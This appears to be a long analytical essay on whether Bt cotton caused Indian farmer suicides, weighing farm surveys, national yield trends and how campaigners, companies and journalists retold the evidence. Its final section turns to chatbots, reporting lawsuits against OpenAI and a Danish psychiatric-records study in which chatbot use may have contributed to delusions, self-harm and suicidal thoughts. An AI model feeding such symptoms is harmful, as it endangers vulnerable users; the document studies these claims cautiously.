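The effect of weather on suicide is easier to isolate than the effect of seed, because a farmer's debts and skill can influence which seed they plant but not whether the year is hot. But heat and seed may both contribute to a suicide, for example if a farmer borrows to buy Bt seed and the crop then fails in a heatwave. Researchers could look for this by combining district suicide records with temperatures and the yearly area under Bt cotton. If the seed made farmers more vulnerable to heat, suicides in cotton districts should have risen more sharply in hot growing seasons after it spread than before, and more sharply than in nearby districts that grew other crops.

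## Whether Bt cotton made farmers richer or poorer

Critics argue that Bt seed led to suicides by lowering farmers' incomes and putting them in debt. Researchers can test whether the seed cut incomes without looking at deaths, and they have better data for it, because farm surveys record which seed each household planted and police suicide figures don't. They also need far fewer people. At about 30 suicides per 100,000 farmers a year, researchers surveying 500 farmers would expect one suicide in roughly seven years, but all 500 farmers have a harvest and costs to report every season.

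If Bt seed made most farmers richer, debts from the seed are unlikely to have caused a large rise in suicides, though they could still have caused some. Suppose the seed raises the yearly income of eight farmers in ten by 5,000 rupees and lowers that of the other two by 8,000. Average income rises by 2,400 rupees, but the loss could be disastrous for those two farmers if they already owed money.

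### Following the same farmers as they switched

The best-known evidence of a gain is Kathage and Qaim's *Economic impacts and impact dynamics of Bt (Bacillus thuringiensis) cotton in India* (2012). They surveyed 533 cotton-farming households in Maharashtra, Karnataka, Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, in four rounds between 2002 and 2008. They estimate that Bt seed raised cotton yields by 24% and profits from cotton by 50%, and that in 2006–08 it raised household consumption, a common measure of living standards, by 18%. They found no sign that the benefits were fading.

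These figures are consistent with each other. If households spent all their extra profit, cotton would have to pay for about 36% of their spending, which is plausible for a cotton farm. But households can also borrow to pay for consumption, so higher consumption doesn't prove lower debt.

Kathage and Qaim's working paper from the year before, *Are the economic benefits of Bt cotton sustainable?*, says that adoption "is associated with" these gains, while the journal article says that Bt "has caused" them. Whether the stronger wording is justified depends mostly on how well their fixed-effects method deals with selection.

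Comparing farmers who grow Bt cotton with those who don't can overstate the seed's benefit, because better farmers may switch first. Suppose a skilled farmer gets 700 kg an acre from ordinary seed and 770 from Bt, while a less skilled neighbour would get 500 and 550. The seed adds 10% for either of them. If only the skilled farmer has switched, comparing the two gives 770 against 500, an apparent gain of 54%. Crost, Shankar and colleagues, in *Bias from farmer self-selection in genetically modified crop productivity estimates*, pointed out that most farm studies had ignored this bias.

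Fixed effects compare the skilled farmer's 770 with his own earlier 700. This removes the effect of anything about him that stays the same throughout the survey, such as his education, soil or skill, even if nobody measured it. It also means that the estimate comes almost entirely from farmers who changed the kind of seed they planted between rounds.

The method doesn't remove the effect of extra care. A farmer who has paid more for seed may give it his best field and more water, fertiliser and weeding, and the estimate then counts the gains from all of these as part of the seed's effect. Statisticians can adjust for fertiliser, but if farmers use more of it because the crop is now safer from bollworms, the adjustment removes part of the seed's real benefit. Changes in a farmer's circumstances can also distort the estimate. If he digs a well in the year he switches, the method can't easily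 separate the well's effect from the seed's.

*Yield and Economic Performance of Organic and Conventional Cotton-Based Farming Systems* suggests that the rapid spread of Bt broke down the supply of ordinary cotton seed, so Kathage and Qaim may also have been comparing Bt partly with poor seed. The paper's field trial grew both kinds in the same soil and weather. Bt yielded 16% more in one crop cycle and 14% more in the next, but its gross margin (income minus direct costs) was 17% higher in one cycle and only 2% higher in the other. The trial shows what is possible with good inputs and advice, while Kathage and Qaim's survey is closer to what happened on ordinary farms.

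Only 198 of the 533 farmers took part in all four survey rounds. People join or leave surveys for many reasons, but a farmer who has lost his land or given up cotton is unlikely to be interviewed about his cotton profits. If Bt seed ruined a small number of farmers, they were the ones the survey was most likely to miss.

### What happened when seed became cheaper

*Price Regulation and the Adoption–Innovation Trade-off*, by Berrutti and Ruzzante (2025), takes another approach to selection. In 2006 Andhra Pradesh, Gujarat and Maharashtra capped the price of Bt seed, and other states did not. A farmer's skill can't explain why his state capped the price, so they compared changes in farming in those states with changes elsewhere, partly using Qaim's survey data. The caps raised adoption by 23 percentage points. Total production costs fell by 24%, insecticide spending by over 25% and labour spending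 by over 38%.

Cheaper seed alone can't explain most of the fall in costs. Seed made up about a fifth of production costs in the early rounds of Kathage and Qaim's survey, so the 40% price cut that Berrutti and Ruzzante found would reduce total costs by about 8%.

But the extra adopters can't explain it either. If 23 farmers in 100 switched and the average labour bill fell by 38%, each of those 23 would have had to cut his labour bill by more than 100%. Farmers who already grew Bt must therefore have cut their costs too, or something else must have changed in the capped states. Berrutti and Ruzzante suggest that farmers were learning to use the technology, and report that their results hold when they allow for other events in each state. Still, Maharashtra's large relief packages began in the same year as its price cap. The study is good evidence that cheap Bt seed spread quickly and that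 costs fell as it spread, but the 24% is not the effect of the seed alone.

The caps also complicate the claim that expensive seed ruined farmers. Berrutti and Ruzzante find that the caps forced Monsanto to cut its royalties for the gene nationwide, which lowered Bt seed prices by 70% in every state. The seed was therefore most expensive when few farmers were planting it.

### Thin margins

A crop that is profitable on average can still easily ruin a farmer. In the survey's 2002–04 rounds, an acre brought in an average of 13,790 rupees and cost 7,650, leaving a profit of 6,140 (figures reprinted by Subramanian (2023) in *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*). A farmer who lost a quarter of that crop would lose more than half of his profit, and one who lost 45% would have no profit.

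Profits also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6,890 rupees. If they followed a bell curve, nearly one plot in five made a loss. By 2006–08 the average profit was 10,320 rupees and the standard deviation 7,730, which would put about one plot in eleven at a loss. So losses probably became less common as Bt spread, but they did not disappear.

Bt seed can reduce this risk in a year of heavy bollworm attack, when it protects a crop the farmer might otherwise have lost. But it can add to the risk in a drought, because it protects very little and he has spent more on seed than he would have on ordinary cotton. This added risk matters most on land without irrigation, which is about two-thirds of India's cotton area.

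### A jump in yields that came too early

The main challenge to the success story came from the entomologist K. R. Kranthi, a former director of India's Central Institute for Cotton Research, and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone. Their *Long-term impacts of Bt cotton in India* (2020) compared 20 years of national and state figures on Bt adoption, yields, fertiliser and insecticide, rather than following farms.

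India's cotton yields jumped in 2003, when Bt covered less than 5% of the country's cotton, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Long-term analysis shows GM cotton no match for insects in India*. Supporters of Bt had credited it with tripling the country's cotton production between 2002 and 2014, a period that includes this jump. Even at 5% coverage, a 24% yield advantage would raise the national yield by only 1.2%. Yields of other crops rose in 2003 too, though by less.

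In *A Long-term Analysis of a Controversial GMO Crop*, Stone adds that farmers sprayed more insecticide in 2003 and 2004, when they would be expected to spray less if Bt had caused the higher yields. He and Kranthi attribute the higher yields mainly to fertiliser and partly to new insecticides. Yields rose only slightly between 2005 and 2007, when most farmers switched to Bt.

Farmers who switched to Bt cotton spent less on insecticide at first. Bt continued to control one major pest, the American bollworm. But another, the pink bollworm, evolved resistance to the toxin, and sap-sucking insects, which Bt doesn't kill, multiplied on the heavily fertilised crop. By 2020 farmers were spending more on insecticide than before Bt arrived. Stone still thinks the activists who called the seed a disaster overstated their case. He had returned to the cotton belt every year and did not see a pattern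 of disaster.

Qaim replied in the same journal. According to ISAAA's *Bt Cotton Adoption in India Impacts Yields, Profits, and Living Standards* (2020), he welcomed the attempt to look at the long term, since pests change, but argued that for 2002–08 his farm survey was more precise and used better methods. He added that the survey showed that the amount of insecticide farmers used had fallen by more than 40%. Plewis replied separately about how to model the long-term data, and Kranthi and Stone cited him in their answer as supporting some of their trends.

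Both sides can be right about much of this. Farmers could have used 40% less insecticide up to 2008 and spent more on it by 2020, after the pests had adapted. Kranthi and Stone make it very hard to believe that Bt tripled production, but a farmer who switched could still have harvested 24% more than with ordinary seed.

The 24% yield advantage in the farm survey is hard to reconcile with national yields. As Bt went from 5% of the cotton land to about 90%, an advantage that large should have raised the national yield by about 20%, unless something else pulled it down. Kranthi and Stone found only a slight rise during the main years of adoption and no improvement in the 13 years before 2020. Poorer land or worse weather could have hidden a gain. Bt's advantage could also have grown while the average yield stayed flat if ordinary seed was deteriorating. Or the advantage in the survey may have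 come from the extra care that farmers gave Bt cotton rather than the seed itself.

National trends don't show which of these explanations is right, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Plewis (2019) recounts in *Adopting Hybrid Bt Cotton* that Gruère and Sun used official statistics up to 2009 to estimate that yields rose by 3–4% for every 10% increase in Bt adoption. That would imply a larger benefit than the farm survey showed. Gruère and Sun adjusted for fertiliser and other inputs, whereas Kranthi and Stone mainly compared the timing of the trends.

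### Northern India

Plewis's own study covers Haryana, Punjab and Rajasthan, which Kathage and Qaim's survey left out. He used an interrupted time series for each state, with data up to 2015 or 2016. Farmers there officially began to plant Bt in about 2005, so he had 10 to 12 yearly observations after the change.

Insecticide fell as a share of farmers' operating costs in all three states. Yields rose clearly only in Rajasthan, where his model implies an increase of 60% between 2005 and 2015. Even there, one of the three official sources of yield data showed no shift. He found no convincing gain in profit anywhere, but no evidence of a fall either.

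This is partly because the new seed was expensive. In Haryana and Rajasthan, seed and insecticide together made up about the same share of farmers' costs as before, so on average farmers spent on seed what they saved on insecticide. In Punjab the combined share fell.

The profit results are weak evidence that Bt made no difference, because they come from yearly surveys of only about 60 to 100 farmers per state. Plewis measured profit as the value of the crop divided by its full cost, including family labour and the rental value of the farmer's own land. In Haryana, the estimated jump in this ratio when Bt arrived was almost exactly zero, but its standard error was 0.34, so the estimate is compatible with an immediate gain or loss equal to half of a farmer's costs.

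Punjab may have had a gain that Plewis was too quick to dismiss. When he assumes that Bt arrived there in 2004, the profit ratio jumps by 0.58, which is statistically significant. He discounts this because the jump is smaller with the official starting date of 2005. Yet he also reports that Punjab's seed costs rose and insecticide costs fell sharply in 2004, and he thinks farmers may have been planting illegal Bt seed that year. If they were, the jump should be bigger with 2004 as the starting date.

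With more years of data, he found no consistent effect of Bt on Punjab's yields. This also weakens his earlier suggestion that falling yields might explain why farmer suicides rose there.

The study has no control group because every cotton state adopted Bt. Anything else that changed around 2005 could have hidden an effect or produced a false one.

### Ballari in the second decade

Subramanian surveyed the same random sample of 320 farming households in Ballari, a district of Karnataka, four times between 2012 and 2017. By then everyone's cotton was Bt, so nobody was giving it special care as an expensive novelty, and there were no cautious late adopters to distort the comparison.

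Average yields and profits varied greatly from season to season. The last column below is the running total for an imaginary farmer who got the average in each surveyed season.

| Season | Yield (kg per acre) | Profit (rupees per acre) | Running total (rupees per acre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 657 | −10,639 | −10,639 |
| 2013–14 | 976 | 4,145 | −6,494 |
| 2015–16 | 380 | −5,248 | −11,742 |
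| 2016–17 | 655 | 18,178 | 6,436 |

This farmer makes money over the four seasons, but he has a net loss until the last one, and a moneylender may demand repayment before then. In 2015 pink bollworms were so numerous that many farmers lost hope and stopped spraying. Pesticide costs fell that season, which would look like an improvement in a table of national spending.

The 2012–13 loss may be less certain than it looks. Production costs that season averaged 37,000 rupees an acre, about four times the figure in Kathage and Qaim's last rounds, although spending on seed and pesticide was similar. Subramanian includes the cost of family labour, and a few farms with very high costs may have raised the average.

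He then used fixed effects to estimate how Bt cotton affected profits, and found no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The estimate was a gain of about 12,800 rupees an acre, with a standard error of about 8,400, which is compatible with a large benefit or a small loss. When he analyzed the surveys two at a time, the estimates ranged from a loss of 28,000 rupees to a gain of 37,000.

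However, these figures don't measure what Bt added to cotton. The sample had no ordinary cotton left, so Subramanian had to use the share of each household's land under Bt cotton. He was therefore comparing farmers who grew more cotton with farmers who grew more of other crops. In his equation for the last two surveys, going from no cotton to all cotton is associated with an extra 752 kg an acre. That is more than the average yield in either season, so it can't be the effect of protection from pests. Subramanian says his estimates are not causal.

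The best evidence from Ballari is therefore the swings, which show that farmers could still lose a great deal of money on Bt cotton in a bad season ten years after it arrived. We can't tell from them whether ordinary cotton would have lost less.

### The gene and the seed that carried it

Whether Bt cotton raised farmers' incomes depends on what they would have planted instead. The gene is useless to a farmer until a seed company puts it into a variety suited to local conditions. In India, companies put it almost entirely into hybrids, which are crosses between two parent lines. Hybrids can yield well, but seed saved from the crop doesn't reliably perform like its parent, so farmers have to buy new seed every year.

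Comparing a hybrid that contains the gene with the same hybrid without it measures the gene's effect. This comparison makes sense for central and southern India, where many farmers were already buying hybrids. In the north, most had grown ordinary varieties whose seed they could save, so the gene and the hybrid arrived together, and Plewis's results reflect both. In Rajasthan, for example, Bt covered 77% of cotton land by 2014, so a 24% advantage would account for a rise of only about 18%. The actual rise was 60%, so the hybrids, extra fertiliser or something unrelated must have caused the rest.

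The hybrids could also do harm that the gene did not. Plewis cites Kranthi's suggestion that companies brought them to the north without enough testing, and that this left the crop especially vulnerable to whitefly and the virus it carries. Whitefly badly damaged Punjab's crop in 2015. The bollworm toxin isn't designed to stop whitefly, so it would be misleading to call this a failure of the gene, although farmers had bought the gene and the hybrid together.

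Critics such as Gutierrez favor another alternative, short-season cotton without the gene, planted close together and harvested before the pink bollworm builds up. Subramanian cites studies suggesting that such varieties could more than double current yields on rain-fed land. If that is right, farmers could have earned more from Bt hybrids than from the cotton they grew before, and the hybrids could still have been a poor choice for the country. Kathage and Qaim's survey couldn't detect this, because hardly anyone was growing the short-season cotton.

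Berrutti and Ruzzante also compared repeated tests of the same cotton varieties at the same field stations and found that the varieties lost 6–7% of their yield each year as pests and diseases adapted. At that rate, a farmer who kept planting one variety would lose a 24% gain in three to four years. Farmers can avoid this by switching to newer varieties, but the price caps that made Bt seed affordable also reduced companies' incentive to develop them. Yields of newly released varieties fell by 30% in the states with price caps. So a study that ends in 2008 and one that begins in 2012 can reach different conclusions and both be right.

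### What remains of the debt explanation

The evidence is against the claim that Bt seed made Indian cotton farmers poorer in general while it was spreading. Extra care and poor ordinary seed may both have inflated the 50% gain in profit, but these biases would have to be very large to make a real loss look like a gain of that size. The northern figures are less encouraging, but they don't show a loss either.

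The critics' case is stronger for the later years. Resistant pests returned, insecticide spending rose again, and Stone concludes that the seed's main lasting effect was to raise the upfront cost of growing cotton. By then the price of the seed itself was a small part of that cost. In Ballari it was less than 6% of production costs in every season surveyed, while fertiliser was between 10% and 29%. A farmer who borrowed to buy all the inputs could still lose heavily when bollworms or drought destroyed the crop.

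*Moving Out of Cotton* (Ramakumar, Raut and Kamble, 2017) describes how growers in two Vidarbha villages switched from cotton to other crops to cope with hardship that had begun in the mid-1990s, before Bt. Farmers with enough credit and suitable land could switch more easily than others, and a district's average profit doesn't show how many had to keep growing cotton.

The timing makes the alleged link to suicide hard to test. Farmers' incomes seem to have risen during the years that the campaign against the seed focused on. The bollworm attack that gave Ballari its smallest harvest of the survey came in 2015–16, after the police had changed how they recorded farmers' suicides, so researchers can't compare deaths in that season with earlier figures. They could still compare districts within the newer figures to check whether suicides rose more in 2015–16 where the pink bollworm did the most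 damage.

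## How campaigners, companies and scientists told the Bt cotton story

Campaigners were linking suicides among Indian farmers to modern farming before Bt cotton went on official sale. In *Poverty and Globalisation*, a BBC lecture, Shiva (2000) spoke of an "epidemic of farmer suicides" in Punjab and of more deaths in Warangal, in the south. She described farmers in debt, on land damaged by waterlogging and pesticides. In *The Suicide Economy Of Corporate Globalisation*, Shiva blamed trade liberalisation for falling crop prices and for corporate seed that farmers couldn't save. The subtitle of *Seeds of suicide*, her book with Kunwar Jalees, refers to seed monopolies and globalisation but not to genes. Bt cotton fitted this argument because farmers had to buy the seed from a company every year.

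Stone observed, in a passage that Salon (2007) reprinted, that both the genetic modification industry and its opponents claimed the suicides as support for their case. In *A Long-term Analysis of a Controversial GMO Crop*, he recalls that Indian cotton was notorious in the late 1990s for pests, debt and suicide, and that hopes for a modified crop were high.

Some early reports came from fields where the seed had failed. A writer for Guernica met film-makers in Warangal in December 2006 as they interviewed farmers who were desperate about their Bt crops. Such reports could well be accurate, since Gruère and colleagues also found disappointing results in some districts and seasons. The writer also wrote that the worsening situation had triggered a wave of suicides that "soon reached" Maharashtra, but most of the rise in suicides there had happened by 2004, when Bt cotton covered 7% of the state's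 cotton land.

A farmer could also be honestly mistaken about what had failed. *The GMO-Suicide Myth*, a 2014 article by the journalist Keith Kloor in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that dealers were selling cheap counterfeit seed that lacked the gene. Kloor quotes Ronald Herring, a political scientist at Cornell University, who says that some buyers mistakenly believed their Bt crop had failed. An interviewer who believed them would have blamed Bt cotton for the failure of non-Bt cotton.

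### Totals that can only rise

Campaigners soon linked Bt seed to the number of farmer suicides across India. In November 2007 the radio programme Living on Earth (2007) reported that as many as 150,000 Indian farmers had died by suicide in a decade, and gave Shiva's explanation, which partly blamed the price of Bt seed. In 2013, according to Kloor, she said on American television that 270,000 had died "since Monsanto entered the Indian seed market" and called it a genocide. Shiva (2017) put the total at 318,000 since 1995.

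The figure of 270,000 farmer suicides is a running total, so it rises every year even when the suicide rate is falling. It also starts in 1995, seven years before Bt cotton's official launch. If the deaths were spread evenly from 1995 to 2012, about 105,000 came before the launch and 165,000 after it. By Plewis's figures, about one farmer in eight in the main cotton states grows cotton, so if cotton growers killed themselves at the same rate as other farmers, at most about 20,000 of those 165,000 grew cotton. Some of them planted ordinary seed, and many of the rest would have killed themselves whatever they planted.

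A 2011 report from New York University calculated that one Indian farmer died by suicide every 30 minutes, which is correct for the 17,638 deaths recorded in 2009. Kloor found an organic food website that had added a cause, claiming that a farmer died every 30 minutes "as a result of Monsanto's GM crops". Even the original figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people in India die by suicide overall. The World Health Organization's estimate is about 170,000 a year, or one every three minutes, so farmers accounted for roughly a tenth of them.

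Repetition also made the claim look better supported than it was. In 2013 Al Jazeera reported that more than 250,000 farmers had died after Monsanto's seed "largely failed". Kloor found that the report's only link led to an opinion column, which relied on an article by Shiva. The director of the documentary *Bitter Seeds* (2011) has said that Shiva suggested the subject and arranged for him to meet people in India. Someone who saw the news story, the column and the film might think three sources agreed, but all three drew on Shiva.

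The film-makers also chose a village "at the center of a suicide epidemic", where they could show how debt burdened families. To learn whether Bt cotton made such epidemics more likely, they would have needed to choose villages by which seed farmers planted and then count the suicides.

### What happened to "in part"

Prince Charles spoke of suicides "stemming in part" from failed GM crops in a video lecture to Navdanya, Shiva's organisation, in October 2008. The official text, *HRH The Prince of Wales delivers the Sir Albert Howard Memorial Lecture*, includes the words "in part". The Independent nevertheless headlined one report "Charles: 'I blame GM crops for farmers' suicides'", though in the article Geoffrey Lean (2008) wrote only that crop failures had "helped to cause" the suicides. Lean quoted the remark with "in part" included in a longer report published the same day, *Charles targets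 GM crop giants in fiercest attack yet*. A day later, Asian Age's *GM crops led to suicides, says Charles* (2008) reported that he had called GM farming techniques "responsible" for the deaths.

In 2012 Herring and a co-author quoted the headline "I blame GM crops for farmer suicides" as the Prince's own words, according to Discover's *The selling of the suicide seeds narrative*, and Kloor did much the same two years later. These writers were defending the crop, and the headline was easier to refute than the weaker claim in the speech. Monsanto had also answered an easier claim in 2008. The company said that farmer suicides "began long before" its seed arrived, which is true and rules out the seed as their original cause, but doesn't refute the claim that the seed was partly responsible.

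The Daily Mail went further that year in an article headed "The GM Genocide", which said that thousands of farmers were dying by suicide "after using" GM crops. That could be true even if the seed did no harm. Plewis's figures imply that about 5.4 million men in the main cotton states grew cotton in 2011. At the police-recorded rate for male farmers, about 22 per 100,000, nearly 1,200 of them would die by suicide each year. Once almost all of them were planting Bt cotton, the number who had died after using it would reach the thousands within two years.

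### One regression and its retellings

Gutierrez and colleagues published their regression on 17 June 2015. In the body of the paper, they write that individual suicides have varied causes, that they had to combine the data by state, and that suicides in Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh began rising before 2002. They use the area under Bt cotton as a stand-in for what farmers spent on seed and insecticide. In their conclusions, they link suicides to the area under Bt cotton "or more likely the combined high costs of Bt seed and insecticide".

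Their abstract omits several of these qualifications. In it, they write that suicide rates in rain-fed areas are "directly related to increases in Bt cotton adoption (i.e., costs)", but they had analysed the number of deaths among all farmers in whole states. The next day a campaign blog reposted the paper's details as *Pier-reviewed study on Bt cotton in India*, adding "cause of suicides" to the heading.

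The Hindu, a national newspaper, covered the paper on 21 June under the headline *Bt cotton responsible for suicides in rain-fed areas, says study* (Venkat, 2015). The article was more careful than the headline suggests. Venkat copied the number of suicides correctly, listed the variables and mentioned an earlier study that credited Bt cotton with higher yields. But the article doesn't mention that the researchers had to combine deaths by state because they lacked individual details, so readers could easily think the study looked at suicides among rain-fed cotton growers. The campaign site GMWatch reposted the article a day later.

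The most enthusiastic version appeared in The Ecologist. Sirinathsinghji, in *GM cotton really is helping to drive Indian farmers to suicide*, wrote that the study "directly links" the suicides to Bt cotton and that the seed brings no benefits to farmers in rain-fed areas. Gutierrez and colleagues had called its use there "questionable". They had also said that pink bollworm can damage rain-fed cotton when it spreads from irrigated fields, an exception that Sirinathsinghji left out. Several details changed as well:

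| | Gutierrez and colleagues | Sirinathsinghji |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer suicides in four states, 2001–10 | 86,607 | 80,607 |
| Yield that about half the area failed to reach | 500 kg per hectare | 5,000 kg per hectare |
| Yield at which costs take 42.2% of revenue | 250 kg per hectare | 300 kg per hectare |
| Share of cotton under Bt | 8% in 2005, 42% in 2006 | 8% in 2004, 46% in 2005 |
| Causes of distress attributed to industry | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

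These errors look like careless copying, because they don't all help the argument. The first lowers the number of deaths. The wrong dates put the spread of Bt cotton a year too early, which makes it easier to credit the seed with the rise in yields after 2004, a claim Sirinathsinghji was disputing. But the missing qualifications all made the case against Bt cotton look stronger.

### From "no evidence of a resurgence" to "debunked"

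Retellings of the 2008 review by Gruère and colleagues simplified it in the other direction, often dropping its caveat that Bt cotton may have added to some farmers' debts. The Guardian titled its report *Indian farmer suicides not GM related, says study* (Randerson, 2008). New Scientist, in an article copied on KICS Forum, declared "GM cotton in the clear" and said the pressures of growing it do not drive poor farmers to suicide. Yet the sentence it quoted from the review denied only that Bt cotton was the "primary cause".

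Some pro-biotechnology groups kept the qualification but put it under a headline that contradicted it. ISAAA's *IFPRI Research Delinks Bt Cotton and Farmer Suicides in India* reports that Bt cotton may have contributed to suicides through debt. ACSH's *Vandana Shiva's Myth Busted*, which covers another study, concedes that the seed may have played a small role in individual cases.

Sarah Fecht went further in an article for the Genetic Literacy Project. She wrote that the review had "debunked" the GM genocide story, and did not mention the districts where its authors thought the seed might have contributed to suicides. She explained that a farmer who borrowed for expensive seed could be in trouble if the crop failed, but not that the review had connected this risk to suicides.

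Fecht also made a mistake with the denominator. Citing the review, she gave a suicide rate of about 1.5 per 100,000 for farmers and 10 per 100,000 for Indians in general, and concluded that farmers were at lower risk. But she also put farmer suicides at about 16,000 a year, and

16,000 / (1.5 / 100,000) ≈ 1.07 billion

which is roughly the population of India, not the number of its farmers. The 1.5 therefore means that farmers accounted for about 15% of all suicides. It doesn't give their risk, which for men in the cotton states was more like 22 per 100,000. At that rate, the million farmers who she says adopted GM cotton "without tragic consequences" would have had about 220 suicides a year even if the seed had no effect.

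Other defenders relied on averages. Lomborg (2014), in *Sensational headlines should not cloud reality of India's GM crop success*, answered the suicide story by pointing to larger harvests and higher incomes, but average incomes can rise even if a minority of farmers are ruined.

Herring made a better argument from adoption. He found it "hard to imagine farmers spreading a technology that is literally killing them". Farmers watch their neighbours' fields and would probably have abandoned a seed that ruined most people who planted it, but they would be much less likely to notice if a seed raised a small risk by a fifth. Adoption is also weaker evidence of approval where ordinary seed is hard to find, as it was in some places.

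Kloor wrote that there seemed to be no evidence that farmers using Bt seed were more likely to die by suicide than others. That is fair, but nobody had collected the data that could show whether they were. A year later, Issues in Science and Technology's *More Doubts about Farmer Suicide Link* (2015) reported that the farmer suicide rate "has actually declined" since GM cotton arrived. Plewis, who did the research it reported, had dated the fall in the male rate to the years after 2005 and called the picture in individual states "less clear" in The Conversation's *Does GM cotton lead to farmer suicide in India*.

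The corrections may also have reached fewer people than the original claim. Biofortified (2008), a blog on plant genetics, found that several science blogs and New Scientist covered the review, but The Guardian was the only popular news outlet that did.

### How each camp certifies its own evidence

Stone's "Constructing Facts" (2012) offers a theory of why the two stories lasted. Its abstract appears in gaddeswarup's *Glenn Stone on Bt cotton narratives in India* (2012). Stone argues that campaign groups confirm one another's reports of failure and avoid rigorous comparisons. Researchers and the biotechnology industry, he argues, reinforce their own account in a similar way by producing, validating and publicising evidence of success. He says they routinely ignore that better farmers adopt the new seed first and give it extra care, a convention that benefits researchers, journals and companies.

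Herring replied in *Reconstructing Facts in Bt Cotton* (2013) that dozens of studies had found benefits. In an extract reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Bt cotton huge success in India defies anti-GMO conspiracy theories* (2014), he describes attributing an interest to researchers as "a strategy for undermining conclusions without accepting any burden of proof". He adds that one of the journals Stone was accusing had published Stone's own work.

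Herring is right that Stone needed more than a shared interest to show that the studies were wrong. But Stone's point about selection and extra care doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and more studies won't remove the bias if they all compare early adopters with late ones. Kathage and Qaim's method dealt with much of the selection, but not with the extra care.

In *Epistemological Depth in a GM Crops Controversy*, the philosopher of science Daniel Hicks (2015) examined the argument over GM crop yields and concluded that the two sides cite different claims because they disagree about what counts as evidence. One view gives priority to controlled experiments. In the other, which Hicks takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, a finding is judged by whether it helps predict what will happen when people use the crop in a particular setting.

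A trial that grows Bt and ordinary cotton side by side in the same soil is excellent evidence on the first view, but on the second it may be of little use for predicting what will happen to a farmer in Vidarbha who has no irrigation and owes money to a moneylender. Hicks adds that even people who shared Cartwright's view could disagree, because they might have different settings in mind. A seed company may want to know what the gene adds to a hybrid it already sells, while Gutierrez and colleagues want to know whether farmers on dry land should plant hybrids at all.

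This helps explain the dispute about yields but explains much less of the dispute about suicide. On either view, it is a mistake to divide farmers' deaths by the whole population of India, or to blame Bt cotton for deaths that happened before anyone planted it.

Biddle (2018) argues in *"Antiscience Zealotry"?* that differences in values explain the GM dispute better than dishonesty or ignorance do. People who care most about protecting poor farmers from ruin may want to act on weak evidence of harm, while those who worry more about losing a useful crop will ask for stronger evidence. Kloor reports that campaigners used stories of Bt cotton's failure to oppose a modified aubergine, which India then put on hold. He also thinks the focus on seed distracted people from the lack of affordable credit. He cites the political economist Anoop Sadanandan, who found the most farmer suicides in the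 states where banks and other institutions lent farmers the least. Some private lenders charged as much as 45% interest.

Not all critics of Indian farm policy blamed the seed for the suicides, either. In *The farm crisis*, a speech at India's parliament, Sainath (2007) called them "a symptom and not the disease".

### Checking an interested source

Shiva dismissed the 2008 review partly because, she said, it drew on studies sponsored by Monsanto and the biotechnology industry. The blogger agrariangrrl (2009), in *covering up the cause of farmer's despair*, wrote that Monsanto and others had commissioned the review itself, whereas Kloor wrote that the industry had not funded it. Knowing who paid for the review would be useful, but it would not change the police counts behind the review's finding about timing or the review's main weaknesses, such as using numbers of deaths instead of rates.

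A source's interest is therefore a reason to check its design and data, but it does not refute its findings. This means checking who chose the fields or cases, what the researchers compared them with, what they left out, and whether outsiders can see the data. Such checks can greatly change the conclusions. Gutierrez and colleagues say that early claims that Bt would raise yields by 70–80% relied on industry data. Kathage and Qaim later found about a third of that gain on farms. Companies can also prevent checks. Gutierrez and colleagues quote a 2009 letter in which 26 American entomologists complained that restrictions on access to GM seed made truly independent research on many critical questions impossible.

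Campaigners' figures need checking too. In *Why Prince Charles is right*, Shiva wrote that Monsanto claimed a yield of 1,500 kg an acre for Bt cotton in India, while most independent studies found 300–400 kg. Subramanian's later survey of Ballari found average yields of 380 to 976 kg, depending on the season. The figure Shiva attributed to Monsanto is well above the average for the best season, and only the worst season's average falls within the range she gave for independent studies, though one district can't establish a national average.

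Her criticism of the seed's price was better supported. She pointed out that Monsanto had lost a competition case over the price and had to lower it. Berrutti and Ruzzante found that more farmers planted Bt seed once states capped its price, which supports her complaint that it had been too expensive. But she also used the case to accuse the review of falsely finding "no clear effect on seed cotton prices". "Seed cotton" is the trade's name for harvested cotton with the seeds still in it, so the review was probably discussing what farmers earned for their crop, not what they paid for seed.

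Prince Charles was partly right as well. In the same sentence as his remark about suicides, he warned that insect resistance would lead to more pesticide use. By 2020, Indian cotton farmers were spending more on insecticide than they had before Bt cotton.

People with a stake also supply much of the evidence about chatbots. Lawyers suing OpenAI say that Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide. Either claim may be true, but checking the first would require Habib's medical and police records, and checking the second would require OpenAI's test conversations. Qualifications have already started to disappear here too. For example, the OECD's incident monitor treated OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania among its users as evidence of a causal link. In the Raine case, the full transcripts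 are under seal, so the public can't yet check either side's account of what ChatGPT told Raine.

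## Surveys and medical records of chatbot users

In 2026, psychiatrists at Aarhus University published a study of doctors' hospital notes, whose contents neither OpenAI nor the people suing it control. The study covered the 53,974 people who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and June 2025.

The researchers searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them separately read these notes for signs that a chatbot may have contributed to a patient's symptoms, then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. They found such signs for 38 patients. Eleven had delusions, 6 had suicidal thoughts or self-harm, 5 had eating disorders, and the other 16 had problems such as mania, obsessions or anxiety.

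"Potentially contributed" is a broad criterion that a note could meet even if the chatbot was only the subject of a delusion, as when a patient believes that it is spying on him. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that psychiatrists were already describing delusions about an "influencing machine" in 1919. Without chatbots, some of the 11 patients might have had similar delusions about their phones.

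The Aarhus researchers say the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. They also say the notes don't show how often such harm occurs.

### What doctors write down

Only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, but staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so actual use was almost certainly far higher. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveys of the public in Germany and Britain and of chatbot users in the United States suggest that roughly 25% to 50% use chatbots for their mental health.

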